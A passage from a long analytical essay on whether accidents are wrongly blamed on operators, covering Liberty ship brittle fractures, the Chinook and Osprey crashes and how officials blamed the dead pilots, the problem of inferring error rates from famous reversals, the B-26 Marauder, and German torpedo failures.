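The Charpy impact test measures how well steel resists this kind of break. A technician cuts a notch in a small steel bar, brings the bar to a chosen temperature and breaks it with a swinging pendulum, which strikes the side opposite the notch. The tougher the steel, the more energy the pendulum loses. Testing bars from the same plate at other temperatures shows the temperature at which the steel turns brittle.

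Williams and Ellinger, metallurgists at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, applied this test to plates from 48 damaged ships (*Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, 1949). They defined a plate's transition temperature as the temperature at which a bar absorbed 20 joules. Among plates less than three-quarters of an inch thick, the average transition temperature was 44°C in those where a crack had started and 12°C in those where one had stopped. Most of the ships had fractured at about -1 to 4°C.

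By this measure, all 19 of the tested plates in which cracks had started were already brittle at 20°C, or room temperature. Yet most of the plates examined met the yards' purchase specifications, which covered strength and chemical composition but not toughness in the cold. The weakness was in the metal, but it was a design defect, because a steelmaker could follow the specifications exactly and still supply brittle plates.

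In March 1943, employees of the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Company told the Truman Committee about faked strength and chemical tests on plates for the Navy and the Maritime Commission, according to the news report *U.S. Steel Tests*. Two months later, a grand jury indicted the company for concealing and destroying test records (*Steel Company Charged*). According to the New York Journal-American, a surveyor from the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected merchant ships, testified that independent inspectors were so scarce that the steel's reliability depended almost entirely on its makers' honesty. But even honestly conducted tests would have passed brittle steel, because a plate can withstand a slow pull and still snap under a sudden load in the cold.

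### How large a flaw could the deck survive?

Engineers can estimate the size of crack that will break a plate. For a crack that goes right through a wide plate, the critical half-length is

a = (K/σ)²/π

where σ is the stress pulling on the plate and K is the steel's fracture toughness, a measure of how strongly it resists the growth of a crack. A shorter crack stays where it is, and a longer one runs.

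TWI gives the calculated stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck as 68 megapascals (MPa), less than a third of what would permanently stretch ordinary ship steel. Williams and Ellinger did not measure K, but they did measure impact energy. Among the thicker plates where cracks had started, it averaged 9.5 joules at the temperatures at which the ships broke. A common rule of thumb estimates K by multiplying the square root of this energy by 14.6, which gives about 45 MPa√m. The calculation is then:

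a = (45/68)²/π ≈ 0.14 metres

The whole crack would have to be about 28 centimetres long, an implausibly large flaw for a welder to leave in a new deck. But the stress may be several times higher at a sharp corner. If it were three times higher, the critical length would fall by a factor of nine, to about three centimetres, and a bad weld could easily contain a flaw that long.

These lengths are rough because the conversion from impact energy is approximate and a flaw in a weld may not go right through the plate. But they show how a poor weld could be harmless in the middle of a deck and break the ship at a corner. Designers could lower the stress at the corners by rounding them. Because the stress is squared in the formula, halving it makes the critical crack four times as long. The yards would have needed steel twice as tough to get the same benefit.

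### Why the cracks kept going

The Truman Committee compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt. A crack in one plate usually stops at the plate's edge, because the next plate is a separate piece of metal. In a welded hull the metal is continuous, so a crack can spread into the next plate, and its sharp tip acts as a notch as it advances. Riveting was safer in this respect, but according to Offbeat Oregon it took three times as long as welding.

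As a compromise, the yards cut long slots in the deck or upper side of a welded ship and covered each slot with a riveted strap, so that a crack would reach a gap and stop. Williams and Ellinger found the straps very effective and took this as strong evidence that cracks spread because the steel was brittle. If each broken plate had instead overloaded its neighbours, the hull would have kept breaking beyond the slot.

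The straps did not save every ship. In February 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke in two off Cape Cod, although both had the four required straps, according to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021). *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) points out that the *Pendleton* had run aground the previous summer and broke in the same part of the hull. Nobody knows whether the grounding contributed to the break.

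### Tracing a crack to its starting point

A brittle crack leaves V-shaped ridges on the broken edge of the plate, and these point back to where the crack began. An investigator can follow them to a particular weld or corner, even in a ship that has broken in two.

The tanker *Capitan* shows how much detail this method can uncover. It broke in two off the American east coast in December 1948, while under tow without cargo. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, followed the ridges to a dent at the top of a steel moulding along the ship's side. When the investigators fitted the broken pieces back together, the dent formed a smooth curve across the break, so it must have been there before the ship broke, and was not caused by the two halves grinding together in the storm. They cut into the moulding and found old, corroded cracks that had started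 between two welds. Apparently the ship had bumped against something like a mooring post, perhaps several times. The cracks then stayed small until a night when the sea was rough and the air temperature fell by about 19°C in twelve hours.

The committee that reviewed the *Capitan* case found that the workmanship had met the standards of the time and that the crew could not have foreseen or prevented the break. Some people blamed the way crews and shippers handled Liberty ships. According to Time, the seamen's union leader Joseph Curran told the Truman Committee in 1944 that the ships were often overloaded, were driven at full speed into heavy seas to keep up with convoys, and came home with too little ballast. Such treatment probably broke some ships. But these were the service conditions of a wartime cargo ship, and the *Schenectady* broke while moored in calm water.

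Accounts of the *Schenectady* disagree about whether its crack began at a bad weld. Thompson notes that the Coast Guard reported defective welds in critical seams, and TWI describes a defective weld at a point where the design already concentrated the stress. Offbeat Oregon instead blames flaws in low-grade steel. Better evidence comes from the investigators who examined the broken ship. According to Williams and Ellinger, representatives of the Navy, the Coast Guard and other bodies traced the fractures in the *Schenectady* and a second tanker to welded joints. The crack very probably began at a weld, and the weld was probably poor, but tougher steel or a smoother shape might have kept the crack from spreading.

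Williams and Ellinger also warned against blaming the welder whenever a crack begins at a weld. Shipbuilders have to do a lot of welding at notches such as corners and the ends of beams, where stress would concentrate even without a weld. Most of the cracks Williams and Ellinger studied started at such notches, and welding was not the main cause, though some did start in defective welds.

### Constance Tipper and the 1946 Board

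The Cambridge metallurgist Constance Tipper led the metallurgical side of the British Admiralty's investigation. She measured how much of a broken surface looked crystalline, a sign of brittle fracture, and related this to the steel's composition and internal structure. Harris and colleagues credit her with showing that composition alone was a poor guide to toughness. Coarse grains in the metal could cancel the benefit metallurgists expected from a high ratio of manganese to carbon.

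The Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* says Tipper showed that the steel, rather than the use of welding, caused the fractures. This fairly defends the welders but understates how much the welded structure mattered. TWI notes that steel of the *Schenectady*'s quality was known to be acceptable in riveted ships.

Harris and colleagues call the suspicion of the welders unfair and unwarranted. They cite a later test on steel from a T2 tanker that broke in two off Boston. The steel turned brittle at about 10°C, and the ship broke when the air was at -1.5°C. They conclude that the steel, not the welding, caused the failure. But the test shows only that the steel was brittle enough for a crack to spread, not whether the crack began in a bad weld, a hatch corner or a dent.

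In April 1943 the US Navy Secretary set up a Board of Investigation, which coordinated the American research. Its final report, in 1946, covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970, about a fifth, had fractured. Only 25 had a complete break across the main deck or the bottom, according to Cushing's summary. Eight of those were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people in all.

The Board attributed the fractures to notches in steel that was sensitive to them at the ships' operating temperatures. It also found that the existing specifications could not exclude such steel. It concluded that "locked-in" stresses, which earlier investigators had suspected and the Truman Committee had discussed at length, did not contribute materially. These stresses remain in a hull when welders join the plates in a bad order and the cooling metal pulls against itself. If they had been the main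 cause, much of the blame would have belonged to the yards, which had often ignored the planned welding order when it slowed production.

This did not entirely clear the welders, because the notches included gaps and cracks in welds. TWI reports that half of the fractures in T2 tankers started in welds away from awkward points in the design. Poor welding therefore seems to have mattered more in the T2 tankers than in the mixed group of ships that Williams and Ellinger examined.

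### Speed and quality at one shipyard

Managers had knowingly accepted some loss of quality. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping wrote to its inspectors, with copies to the yards, that finishing serviceable ships early was "of greater national importance than the high measure of perfection required for full durability". The Maritime Commission's production division discussed the letter without objecting, according to an account Thompson cites.

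Thompson tried to measure the loss of quality using records from Calship. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) concludes that part of the yards' rise in productivity came from lower quality. The 1997 working paper reports that 63 of 306 standard Liberty ships from the yard developed significant fractures, and that 19 of those 63 had at least one fracture that sank or endangered the ship. Ships built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to crack, even after Thompson allowed for the length of each ship's war service and the date work on it began.

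Among ships started before May 1943, the model's predicted risk of a fracture over two and a half years was almost zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours of direct labour and nearly a third for one that took 350,000. For ships started after that, when design changes from earlier in the year had come into force, the predicted risk at 350,000 hours was about a tenth.

This pattern is consistent with hurried welders doing worse work, but it does not prove that they did. While the hours per ship were falling, Calship was installing bigger cranes, assembling larger sections away from the slipway and buying more welding equipment. Thompson notes that some yards' automatic welding machines weakened important joints. A ship built with few hours of labour may therefore have had weaker welds because of the machines rather than carelessness. The model also did not account for the batch of steel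 used in each ship or the temperature of the seas where it sailed. The near-zero risk for the most slowly built ships depends on a few early ones, some of which Calship built before the yard was finished.

The drop from a third to a tenth has a similar weakness. Thompson compared ships started before and after a date, so anything else that improved at about that time would look like an effect of the new design. The Board reported in 1944 that yards had become more careful about welding procedures since January 1943. The design changes probably caused most of the drop, since rounding a corner or stopping a crack ought to help however good the welds are, but better supervision may have caused some of it.

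### How much each cause contributed

None of these investigations gives the share of fractures due to welders, managers, designers or steel, and most fractures needed more than one cause. But we can ask roughly how many fractures would have remained if one of these factors had been better.

Tougher steel would probably have prevented the most fractures. Cracks might still have started at bad welds and square corners, but far fewer would have spread. The transition temperatures of plates from Liberty ships ranged from about -4 to 66°C, according to Harris and colleagues. The specification allowed this whole range, so the quality of individual plates was partly a matter of luck.

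Better design would have prevented nearly as many fractures. The Liberty's designers kept square hatch corners that had been acceptable in a riveted ship, but the welded hull had nothing to stop a crack. They had some excuse, because Harris and colleagues know of only one notable brittle fracture before these ships, in a Belgian bridge in 1938. By May 1943, however, the National Bureau of Standards was telling the Coast Guard that most hot-rolled steel was sensitive to notches in the cold, and that the obvious solution was good welding practice and fewer notches.

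Perfect welding would have prevented perhaps half of the fractures in the T2 tankers, but a smaller share of fractures overall. It might well have saved the *Schenectady*, but it would not have prevented a crack that began at a hatch corner.

The managers' share of the blame is harder to separate because their decisions partly took effect through the welders' work. Managers hired beginners, rewarded speed and tolerated weak inspection. By July 1942 enemy attacks had sunk American merchant ships faster than the yards could replace them, and a cargo ship that might crack in a year was more useful than one still on the slipway. Putting speed first was reasonable in a war, but managers who did so could not fairly expect peacetime standards from a new welder.

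Under the substitution test, a trainee who left a small gap in a difficult weld would usually be excused, because another trainee with the same few weeks of practice might easily have left one. The welders who packed grooves with scrap iron would not be excused, because they knew the joints were bad and most welders under the same pressure presumably did not do this.

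## Judging the crew when the evidence is incomplete: the Chinook and Osprey crashes

Investigators could often tell from a ship's broken plates where the crack had begun, but after an air crash, fire may have destroyed the parts that mattered, and the people who could explain what happened may be dead. An investigator can conclude that the crew erred, that the equipment failed, that both happened, or that the cause is unknown. An unknown cause is unsatisfying, so officials may be tempted to blame the crew simply because no one has found anything wrong with the aircraft.

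An RAF Chinook helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, and a US Marine Corps Osprey crashed in Arizona in 2000. In both cases senior officers blamed the dead pilots, and each government took more than a decade to withdraw or correct those statements.

### The Chinook on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994, Chinook ZD576 left Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness, with a crew of four and 25 passengers who worked in security and intelligence. Seventeen minutes later it flew into a cloud-covered hill on the Mull of Kintyre, a Scottish headland, killing everyone aboard. The pilots were Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook. Their aircraft, newly rebuilt to the HC-2 standard, had joined their detachment two days earlier.

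*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent review led by a retired Scottish judge, gives the fullest account of the Chinook crash. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and fire damaged or destroyed almost the whole fuselage. Tony Cable, the civilian engineer who examined the wreckage, called the evidence "remarkably thin".

Data from the navigation computer, which survived the crash, showed that someone in the cockpit had selected the next waypoint about 0.8 nautical miles short of the first, which was near the Mull's lighthouse. The computer would then have indicated a left turn, up the coast, but the aircraft kept going towards the hill. It crashed 0.95 nautical miles after the waypoint change, a distance that takes about 20 seconds at its final ground speed of 174 knots. Just before impact it was climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute,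 and in the last four seconds the pilots apparently pulled the nose up at full power.

That climb was far too gentle. The safe altitude for the area was 2,400 feet, and the last height the computer stored was 468 feet. At 1,000 feet per minute, the pilots would have needed almost two minutes to reach 2,400 feet.

The RAF's three-officer Board of Inquiry concluded that the crew had most probably chosen the wrong rate of climb. The officers thought it less likely that the crew had chosen a suitable rate and failed to achieve it, or had not yet decided what to do. They believed Tapper had probably made an error of judgement but did not find either pilot negligent. Negligence is a more serious charge than error, because a pilot who takes proper care can still make a mistake.

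Senior officers then reviewed the report. Air Vice Marshal John Day, who commanded the group that owned the aircraft, found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". His superior, Air Chief Marshal William Wratten, agreed.

### How much proof a finding needs

RAF regulations allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The RAF had adopted this rule after a working party recognised in 1983 that RAF inquiries were unfair to the dead. A living officer could question witnesses, give evidence and, if the RAF disciplined him, defend himself at a fresh hearing, but a dead officer had nobody to represent him and no appeal.

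Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning a claim must be more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The RAF's rule was stricter than both, and Philip and colleagues concluded that even a speculative doubt should have prevented a finding of negligence.

In 1996 a Scottish sheriff heard 18 days of evidence about the crash. He used the civil standard, the least demanding of the three, and still could not determine the cause. He thought the board had made a speculative leap. The board had picked the most probable of several explanations, but even the most probable explanation can be more likely false than true. If three explanations have chances of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, the first is the best guess but has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong.

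Investigators have to be equally careful when they find no fault in the wreckage. Cable said he would probably have found signs of a malfunction if there had been one, but could not be certain. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of a malfunction before he started, and his examination would detect four out of five malfunctions. Finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 8 per cent. A civil court could then reasonably accept that the aircraft had been working, but an officer who had to have no doubt whatsoever could not.

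### The case for the reviewing officers

Day and Wratten could find the pilots negligent without knowing exactly what had happened if the pilots were negligent in every plausible version of events. The pilots had planned to navigate by sight, which at their speed required them to see at least 5.5 kilometres ahead. If they saw cloud over the Mull, they should have slowed down or turned away, and if they could not see, they should already have been climbing steeply to the safe altitude.

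The Ministry of Defence made a version of this argument for years. It said the change of waypoint showed that the crew were in control, that they would have noticed any catastrophic fault by then, and that they were negligent whether or not they could see the Mull at that moment. Simulations by Boeing, which made the Chinook, and by a government laboratory were both consistent with a steady climb at 150 knots, and Cable found that both engines had been running normally.

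This makes it likely, but not certain, that the pilots made a mistake. Even the commander of the Chinook's home base disagreed with the board. He did not recognise such a climb as a Chinook technique, and suggested that the crew had meant to follow the coast by sight and had been distracted before they could turn. He still thought Tapper had failed in his duty. But if the crew did mean to turn, a jammed control could also have stopped them, and Cable could not rule one out. In 2002 a House of Lords committee found that the RAF had not proved that the pilots were in control before the crash.

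Day and Wratten told Philip and colleagues that they had not considered why the pilots would have acted against their instinct and training, because that would have been speculation. They should have considered it, because when two experienced pilots appear to have done something very unlikely, an investigator has some reason to question whether they did it.

### The engine software

The HC-2's engines had a new digital control system. In 1993 the establishment that tested aircraft for the Ministry could not verify the system's software and would not support the helicopter's release to the RAF. Its testers called the risk "unquantifiable" and recommended extra checks before flight, a weight limit of 18 tonnes and other restrictions. The Ministry adopted the restrictions and released the helicopter that November. It did not grant a full release until September 1998, after the manufacturer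 updated the software. In 2000 a parliamentary committee found the Ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing.

These were good reasons to question the release, but they are weak evidence about this crash. The software could have contributed without damaging anything. The testers had warned that the cockpit's "Engine Fail" light might come on falsely and stay on for about 12 seconds. A crew with only 20 seconds to turn or climb might have spent most of that time on a false alarm, but nobody has any evidence that this happened.

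### The 2011 review and the families' campaign

Philip and colleagues recommended that the Ministry set aside the finding of gross negligence and consider apologising to the pilots' families. In July 2011 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, told Parliament that the finding should not stand and that the exact cause would never be established, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011).

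For years the Ministry had said it would reconsider if somebody produced new evidence. But the two officers had misapplied a rule to the existing evidence, and correcting that error did not require new evidence.

Clearing the pilots of negligence did not prove that the Chinook was defective. There was too little evidence to condemn the pilots, and there is also too little to say that the software or the controls caused the crash. But the RAF could reasonably inspect the fleet's controls on suspicion alone, because an unnecessary inspection takes some time and money, while a wrong finding of negligence can ruin a dead pilot's reputation. Fitting recorders was another sensible precaution. The RAF had decided to do this before the crash but did not finish until 2002.

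Since 2024, relatives of the dead have called for a judge-led public inquiry and the release of all the files, according to Morning Star's *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families*. In 2025 they began legal action to obtain an inquiry and objected that the Ministry had closed some documents until 2094. By the summer of 2026 they still had no inquiry, and one victim's son rejected the argument that it was too late for one. West Coast Today's *Chinook families take MoD complaints to information watchdog* reports that relatives have also complained to the Information Commissioner about how the Ministry handled their private information.

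A new inquiry probably could not determine why ZD576 crashed, because so little physical evidence survived. But it could examine more fully whether the Ministry should have let the helicopter carry passengers in June 1994, since that question depends on documents.

### The Osprey at Marana

The MV-22 Osprey has a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point upwards for take-off and landing and tilt forwards to fly like an aeroplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, during the Marine Corps' final trials of the Osprey, one crashed at the airport in Marana, Arizona, killing all 19 Marines aboard. The pilots were Lieutenant Colonel John Brow and Major Brooks Gruber.

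Brow and Gruber were following another Osprey. The lead crew started down late, arrived about 2,000 feet too high with a tailwind, and descended steeply instead of going around. Brow and Gruber had trouble keeping their position. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Defense Secretary appointed after a second fatal crash that year, they lost control at about 300 feet, while flying forwards at 40 knots and falling at more than 2,000 feet per minute, a rate that would bring them to the ground in less than nine seconds.

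They had almost certainly entered a vortex ring state, which can occur when an aircraft descends fast with little forward speed. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down, but in a fast descent, air also rushes up past the rotor. If this upward flow is nearly as fast as the air the rotor is pushing down, some of that air curls up around the blade tips and passes through the rotor again, and the rotor loses lift. Adding power to stop the fall strengthens this circulation and reduces lift further. A pilot can recover by gaining forward speed, which carries the rotor into undisturbed air.

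A helicopter in this state usually drops roughly level and lands hard. The Osprey's rotors are far apart, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it. The aircraft then rolls towards the side that has lost lift, and the pilot or the automatic controls can make the roll worse by trying to correct it. Brow and Gruber's Osprey hit the ground upside down.

### The tests that were cut

Osprey managers originally planned to test the aircraft's handling in 103 flight conditions, including some meant to investigate the vortex ring state. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's auditors, the managers cut this to 49 to save money and time, and test pilots flew only 33. The 16 conditions they skipped were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with heavy loads.

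It is uncertain whether the cancelled tests would have revealed the danger. Before the crash, test pilots had tried low-speed descents of up to 1,700 feet per minute, mainly to check that the limit in the manual was safe. After the crash, they entered a full vortex ring state seven times, at between 2,600 and 3,900 feet per minute. More tests like the early ones might have ended before reaching that state. But testers who set out to find where pilots lose control would probably have found it, and could have done so at a safe height.

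The manual's warning not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute below 40 knots appeared under "settling with power", which in the Navy means having too little power to stay up. It belonged under "power settling", a Navy term for the vortex ring state. The engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army, where the meanings of the two terms are swapped. The manual contained nothing else about the vortex ring state. The airspeed indicator was also unreliable at and below 40 knots, so pilots could not easily tell when the limit applied.

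### The case against the Osprey's pilots

The evidence against this crew is much stronger than the evidence against the Chinook crew. The Osprey had a flight recorder, and investigators found no sign of a mechanical failure. Marine helicopter pilots learned in basic training to descend no faster than 800 feet per minute, and the crew were descending at about two and a half times that rate. They could have broken off the approach, since this was an exercise. Later tests suggest that a crew who kept to the limit would have had a wide margin of safety. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program concluded that both Osprey crews had flown in a way that was inconsistent with the risk.

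But the recorder could not show what the pilots understood. The Panel thought it was not obvious that they grasped the danger, and found that the Osprey gave less warning of it than most helicopters do. The lead crew also exceeded the limit, which suggests under the substitution test that other pilots might have done the same. This is only modest evidence, because the second crew was following the lead crew. *Chain of Errors Caused Fatal Osprey Crash* (Garamone, 2000) reports that the Marine Corps suspended the lead pilots as aircraft commanders for six months.

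William Lawrence, who had run the Osprey's testing from 1985 to 1988, blamed the crash on poor design and possibly inadequate training. *Osprey Odyssey*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes him telling a congressman that the crew "could not have understood" how to prevent it.

No part broke at Marana. The crew made an error, and the programme had left them badly prepared for its consequences. The untested danger and the misplaced warning were clearly latent conditions. It is harder to say whether the Osprey's tendency to roll was a design defect, because the Panel found no fundamental flaw in the tiltrotor concept and thought that better limits, training and warnings could manage the risk.

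### What officials said about the pilots

In May 2000 a Marine Corps spokesperson denied press reports that investigators would find pilot error, and said the investigators were still considering several causes (Bakkar-Poe, 2000, *Reports of pilot error are false*). Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, presented the results on 27 July. According to the Congressional Record (2012), a news release that day quoted the Marine commandant as saying that the pilots' drive to accomplish the mission "appears to have been the fatal factor". The transcript of McCorkle's briefing (DoD, 2000) has "fatal flaw" instead.

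McCorkle told reporters that he preferred "human factors" to "pilot error", which to him suggested a deliberate shortcut. He also read out a conclusion that the crash did not appear to result from any design factor specific to tiltrotors. Elsewhere in their report, the investigators had written that the Osprey seemed less forgiving than ordinary helicopters, and that losing control without warning was an "excessively grave" consequence of exceeding its limits. GAO quoted those passages, but the release was mainly about the pilots.

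Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina, whose constituents included Gruber's widow, campaigned for years to clear both men. Early in 2016 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, wrote him a six-page letter. POGO's *Pilots Officially Cleared of Responsibility in V-22 Crash* reports that Work disagreed that the pilots' drive was "the fatal factor". He thought the events leading up to the crash had made it, or one like it, probable or perhaps inevitable.

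Marine Corps Times' *The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers* (2016) describes Work's letter as formally absolving the pilots, which slightly overstates what he wrote. Work rejected the idea that the pilots were mainly to blame, but he also wrote that human factors "undoubtedly contributed" (quoted in LaPorta, 2017, *Lawsuit seeks records regarding 2000 V-22 Osprey crash*).

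### Who investigates, and what each side stands to lose

Day and Wratten were responsible for keeping the Chinook fleet flying as well as for judging its pilots. A parliamentary committee thought the dual role damaged their "perceived objectivity", though it did not question their integrity. McCorkle had a similar conflict, because he ran Marine aviation and was the reviewing authority for the Marana investigation.

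In both cases the investigators were more careful than their superiors. The RAF's board refused to find negligence, and the Marana investigators criticised the Osprey as well as its crew. Senior officers made the harshest judgements later, when they reviewed the evidence or wrote the announcement. An independent investigator may therefore not help much if he or she reports to the same officers and leaves them to announce the result.

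Investigators inside the chain of command can also clear a crew. After another Osprey crashed in North Carolina in December 2000, a command investigation led the Marine Corps to call the crew "without fault", according to CNN (2001). A hydraulic line had failed, and a software fault had made the failure much worse. The Marine Corps (2023) attributed a 2022 crash in California, which killed five, to a clutch problem that cut the power to one rotor. Seapower's *Statement from the V-22 Joint Program Office (PMA-275)* says investigators found no error by the crew. Both crashes involved a physical failure that investigators could find. Investigators' independence probably matters most when they can't find one, because the verdict then depends more on judgement.

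Britain gradually separated investigating accidents from assigning blame. From 1997, boards of inquiry could no longer attribute blame or negligence for deaths and serious injuries. Service Inquiries replaced them in 2008, and in 2011 the Ministry of Defence created a professional accident investigation branch outside the operational chain of command. In the United States, the services usually run a confidential safety investigation alongside a legal one that they can publish. Witnesses may speak more freely in the safety investigation, but outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions.

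A finding against the crew damages the pilots' reputations and can end the careers of any who survive. It harms the service much less than a finding against the aircraft, which may mean grounding a fleet it needs. The Marines planned to buy 360 Ospreys, their old helicopters were wearing out, and Congress was watching the programme closely. Marine Corps Times quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jim Schafer, a test pilot who was flying behind the two Ospreys that night, saying his team felt obliged to report favourably on the aircraft. A design defect could have meant expensive changes and lost orders for the manufacturers, Bell and Boeing.

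### Suing the government or the manufacturer

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their military service. The rule also blocks most claims by their families, even when a commander or a military test programme was negligent.

A family can sue the manufacturer instead, but *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) made this harder. David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew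 about.

A family therefore has a better chance if the manufacturer built a part wrongly than if it built the part as the government had approved. The two rulings also make courts less likely to examine a design defect, since a lawsuit that fails early may never force anyone to produce test records or testify under oath. In 2017, Jones and the widows of Brow and Gruber sued under the Freedom of Information Act, asking only for records that might explain why the Marine Corps had blamed the pilots.

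## How often the blame is wrong and how much delay it causes

The torpedo, rifle, ship and aircraft cases suggest that officials who blame operators are usually wrong and that blaming operators delays repairs. Both claims are plausible, but a handful of famous cases is poor evidence for the first, and the dates in those cases only partly support the second.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

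People seldom write about an accident whose first explanation held up. If a board correctly finds that a pilot ignored a fuel warning, hardly anyone reads the report again. An accident may become the subject of a book or a parliamentary debate, though, if somebody discovers twenty years later that the fuel gauge was faulty.

Suppose investigators blame operators 1,000 times and are wrong in 100 of those cases. Suppose authors write about one in ten of the wrong findings but only one in 300 of the right ones. A reader would find ten cases of wrong blame and three of correct blame, and might conclude that about three-quarters of the findings were wrong, when the true figure would be 10 per cent.

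In this example, 90 wrong findings also stay unknown. Investigators are more likely to discover a mistake when the equipment keeps failing, as the Mark 14 torpedo did, or when relatives campaign for years, as they did after the Chinook crash. They may never reexamine a single crash that burned the evidence. Known reversals therefore show the minimum number of wrong findings, but not how often findings are wrong.

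Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of military accident findings that were later reversed. Between December 1941 and August 1945, the US Army Air Forces had 52,651 aircraft accidents in the continental United States alone, 6,039 of them fatal. A few well-known reversals provide almost no evidence of how often investigators of those accidents were wrong.

Deciding what counts as a reversal is also hard. The British government, for example, withdrew the finding of gross negligence against the Chinook pilots without establishing what had caused the crash. A better study would pick closed cases at random and give the evidence, without the original verdict, to new investigators. That study would still measure how often investigators disagree, which is not quite the same as how often the original investigators were wrong.

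### The B-26 Marauder

The B-26 Marauder, a twin-engined American bomber, is a counterexample because many people blamed the aircraft for trouble that came partly from inexperience. The Army bought it from drawings, without a long period of experiment, according to the U.S. Army Air Forces' *Case History of B-26 Airplane Project* (1945). It invited bids in March 1939 and accepted the aircraft in February 1941, less than three months after the first flight. The Army had set no limit on landing speed, and the manufacturer, Martin, chose a small wing that made the bomber fast. It landed at about 130 miles per hour and could stall if the pilot slowed too much.

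39th Squadron Marauders' *MARTIN 1/9 B26 MARAUDER* describes young pilots fresh from flying school who could not cope with the landing speed or with flying on one engine. Experienced mechanics were also scarce. The joke at MacDill Field in Florida, "One a day in Tampa Bay", was an exaggeration, since B-26s had 304 accidents of all kinds nationwide in 1943, 85 of them fatal.

The aircraft also had real faults. In April 1941 the Army grounded every B-26 because of landing-gear failures, which investigators traced to badly heat-treated struts and possibly to brittleness from chrome plating. That September the gear failed again because the hydraulic system had lost its oil. At least four times, a faulty switch turned a propeller's blades edge-on to the air, so the propeller stopped producing thrust.

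When hydraulic failures continued in March 1942, investigators thought the crews probably had not learned how the system worked, and Martin put instruction placards in the cockpits. Engineers later increased the amount of hydraulic fluid, improved the valves and kept air out of the system, so blaming the crews evidently did not stop the Army from improving the equipment.

Many B-26s also lost engine power while taking off over Tampa Bay and ended up in the water, according to 39th Squadron Marauders. On 8 December 1942, one B-26 swung violently to the left after take-off, stalled and crashed near MacDill, killing all six men aboard. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Martin B-26B Marauder 41-17789, Tuesday 8 December 1942* mentions a finding about the drive shaft of the left fuel pump, so the left engine had probably failed. Better training in flying on one engine might have saved some crews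 in this position, but sound engines would have prevented the emergency.

In April 1942 a board under Major General Carl Spaatz spent four days reviewing the B-26. It concluded that the aircraft needed modifications before it was fit for operations, but that production should continue. The Truman Committee later recommended stopping production, according to Weapons and Warfare. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, gave the investigation to the pilot James Doolittle. One B-26 pilot told Defense Media Network that "the real reason for its poor reputation was inexperienced instructors", although he also remembered propellers that ran out of control.

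The best-known design change was a longer wing, which the Army ordered on 5 September 1941, before most of the training accidents. Historic Wings (2012) tells a popular story in which Martin lengthened the wing at once after Senator Harry Truman threatened to cancel its contract. In fact, the change was slow to arrive. At Martin's main plant, in Baltimore, it began with the 982nd aircraft, which cannot have appeared much before 1943 because Martin's two plants together had delivered only 1,024 B-26s by the end of 1942.

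The table compares the B-26 with the B-25, another twin-engined bomber that the Army ordered after the same competition. It gives accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the continental United States. The fatal rates are calculated from fatal accidents and hours flown.

| Year | B-26, all accidents | B-25, all accidents | B-26, fatal | B-25, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 162 | 104 | 51 | 27 |
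| 1943 | 65 | 44 | 18 | 13 |
| 1944 | 37 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| 1945 (to August) | 31 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

The accident rates of the B-26 and the B-25 both fell by 77 per cent between 1942 and 1944, although only the B-26 got a larger wing. More experienced instructors, pilots and mechanics probably helped both types, and could account for most of the B-26's improvement. The B-26's landing speed hardly changed, partly because the aircraft kept getting heavier, so pilots must have learned to handle it.

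Yet in 1944 the B-26 still had about one and a half times as many accidents per hour as the B-25, and about twice as many fatal ones, most likely because its design left pilots less room for mistakes. These figures are not conclusive, because they combine trainees with experienced crews and short wings with long ones, and both types received other modifications. But they suggest that instruction lowered the accident rate more than the longer wing did, and that the B-26 remained harder to fly safely. If the Army had accepted the aircraft's bad reputation, it would have abandoned a bomber that by 1944 had the lowest combat loss rate of any American bomber in Europe.

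### The German torpedo failures

The German navy had much the same torpedo trouble as the Americans, but two years earlier. The commander of its submarines took his captains' complaints seriously, so if disbelief were the main cause of delay, the Germans should have fixed their torpedoes faster.

Military Analysis (2008) lists defects in the contact detonator, the magnetic detonator and the depth control. Nedelchev points out in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* that the many people who blame the magnetic detonator for everything are only partly right.

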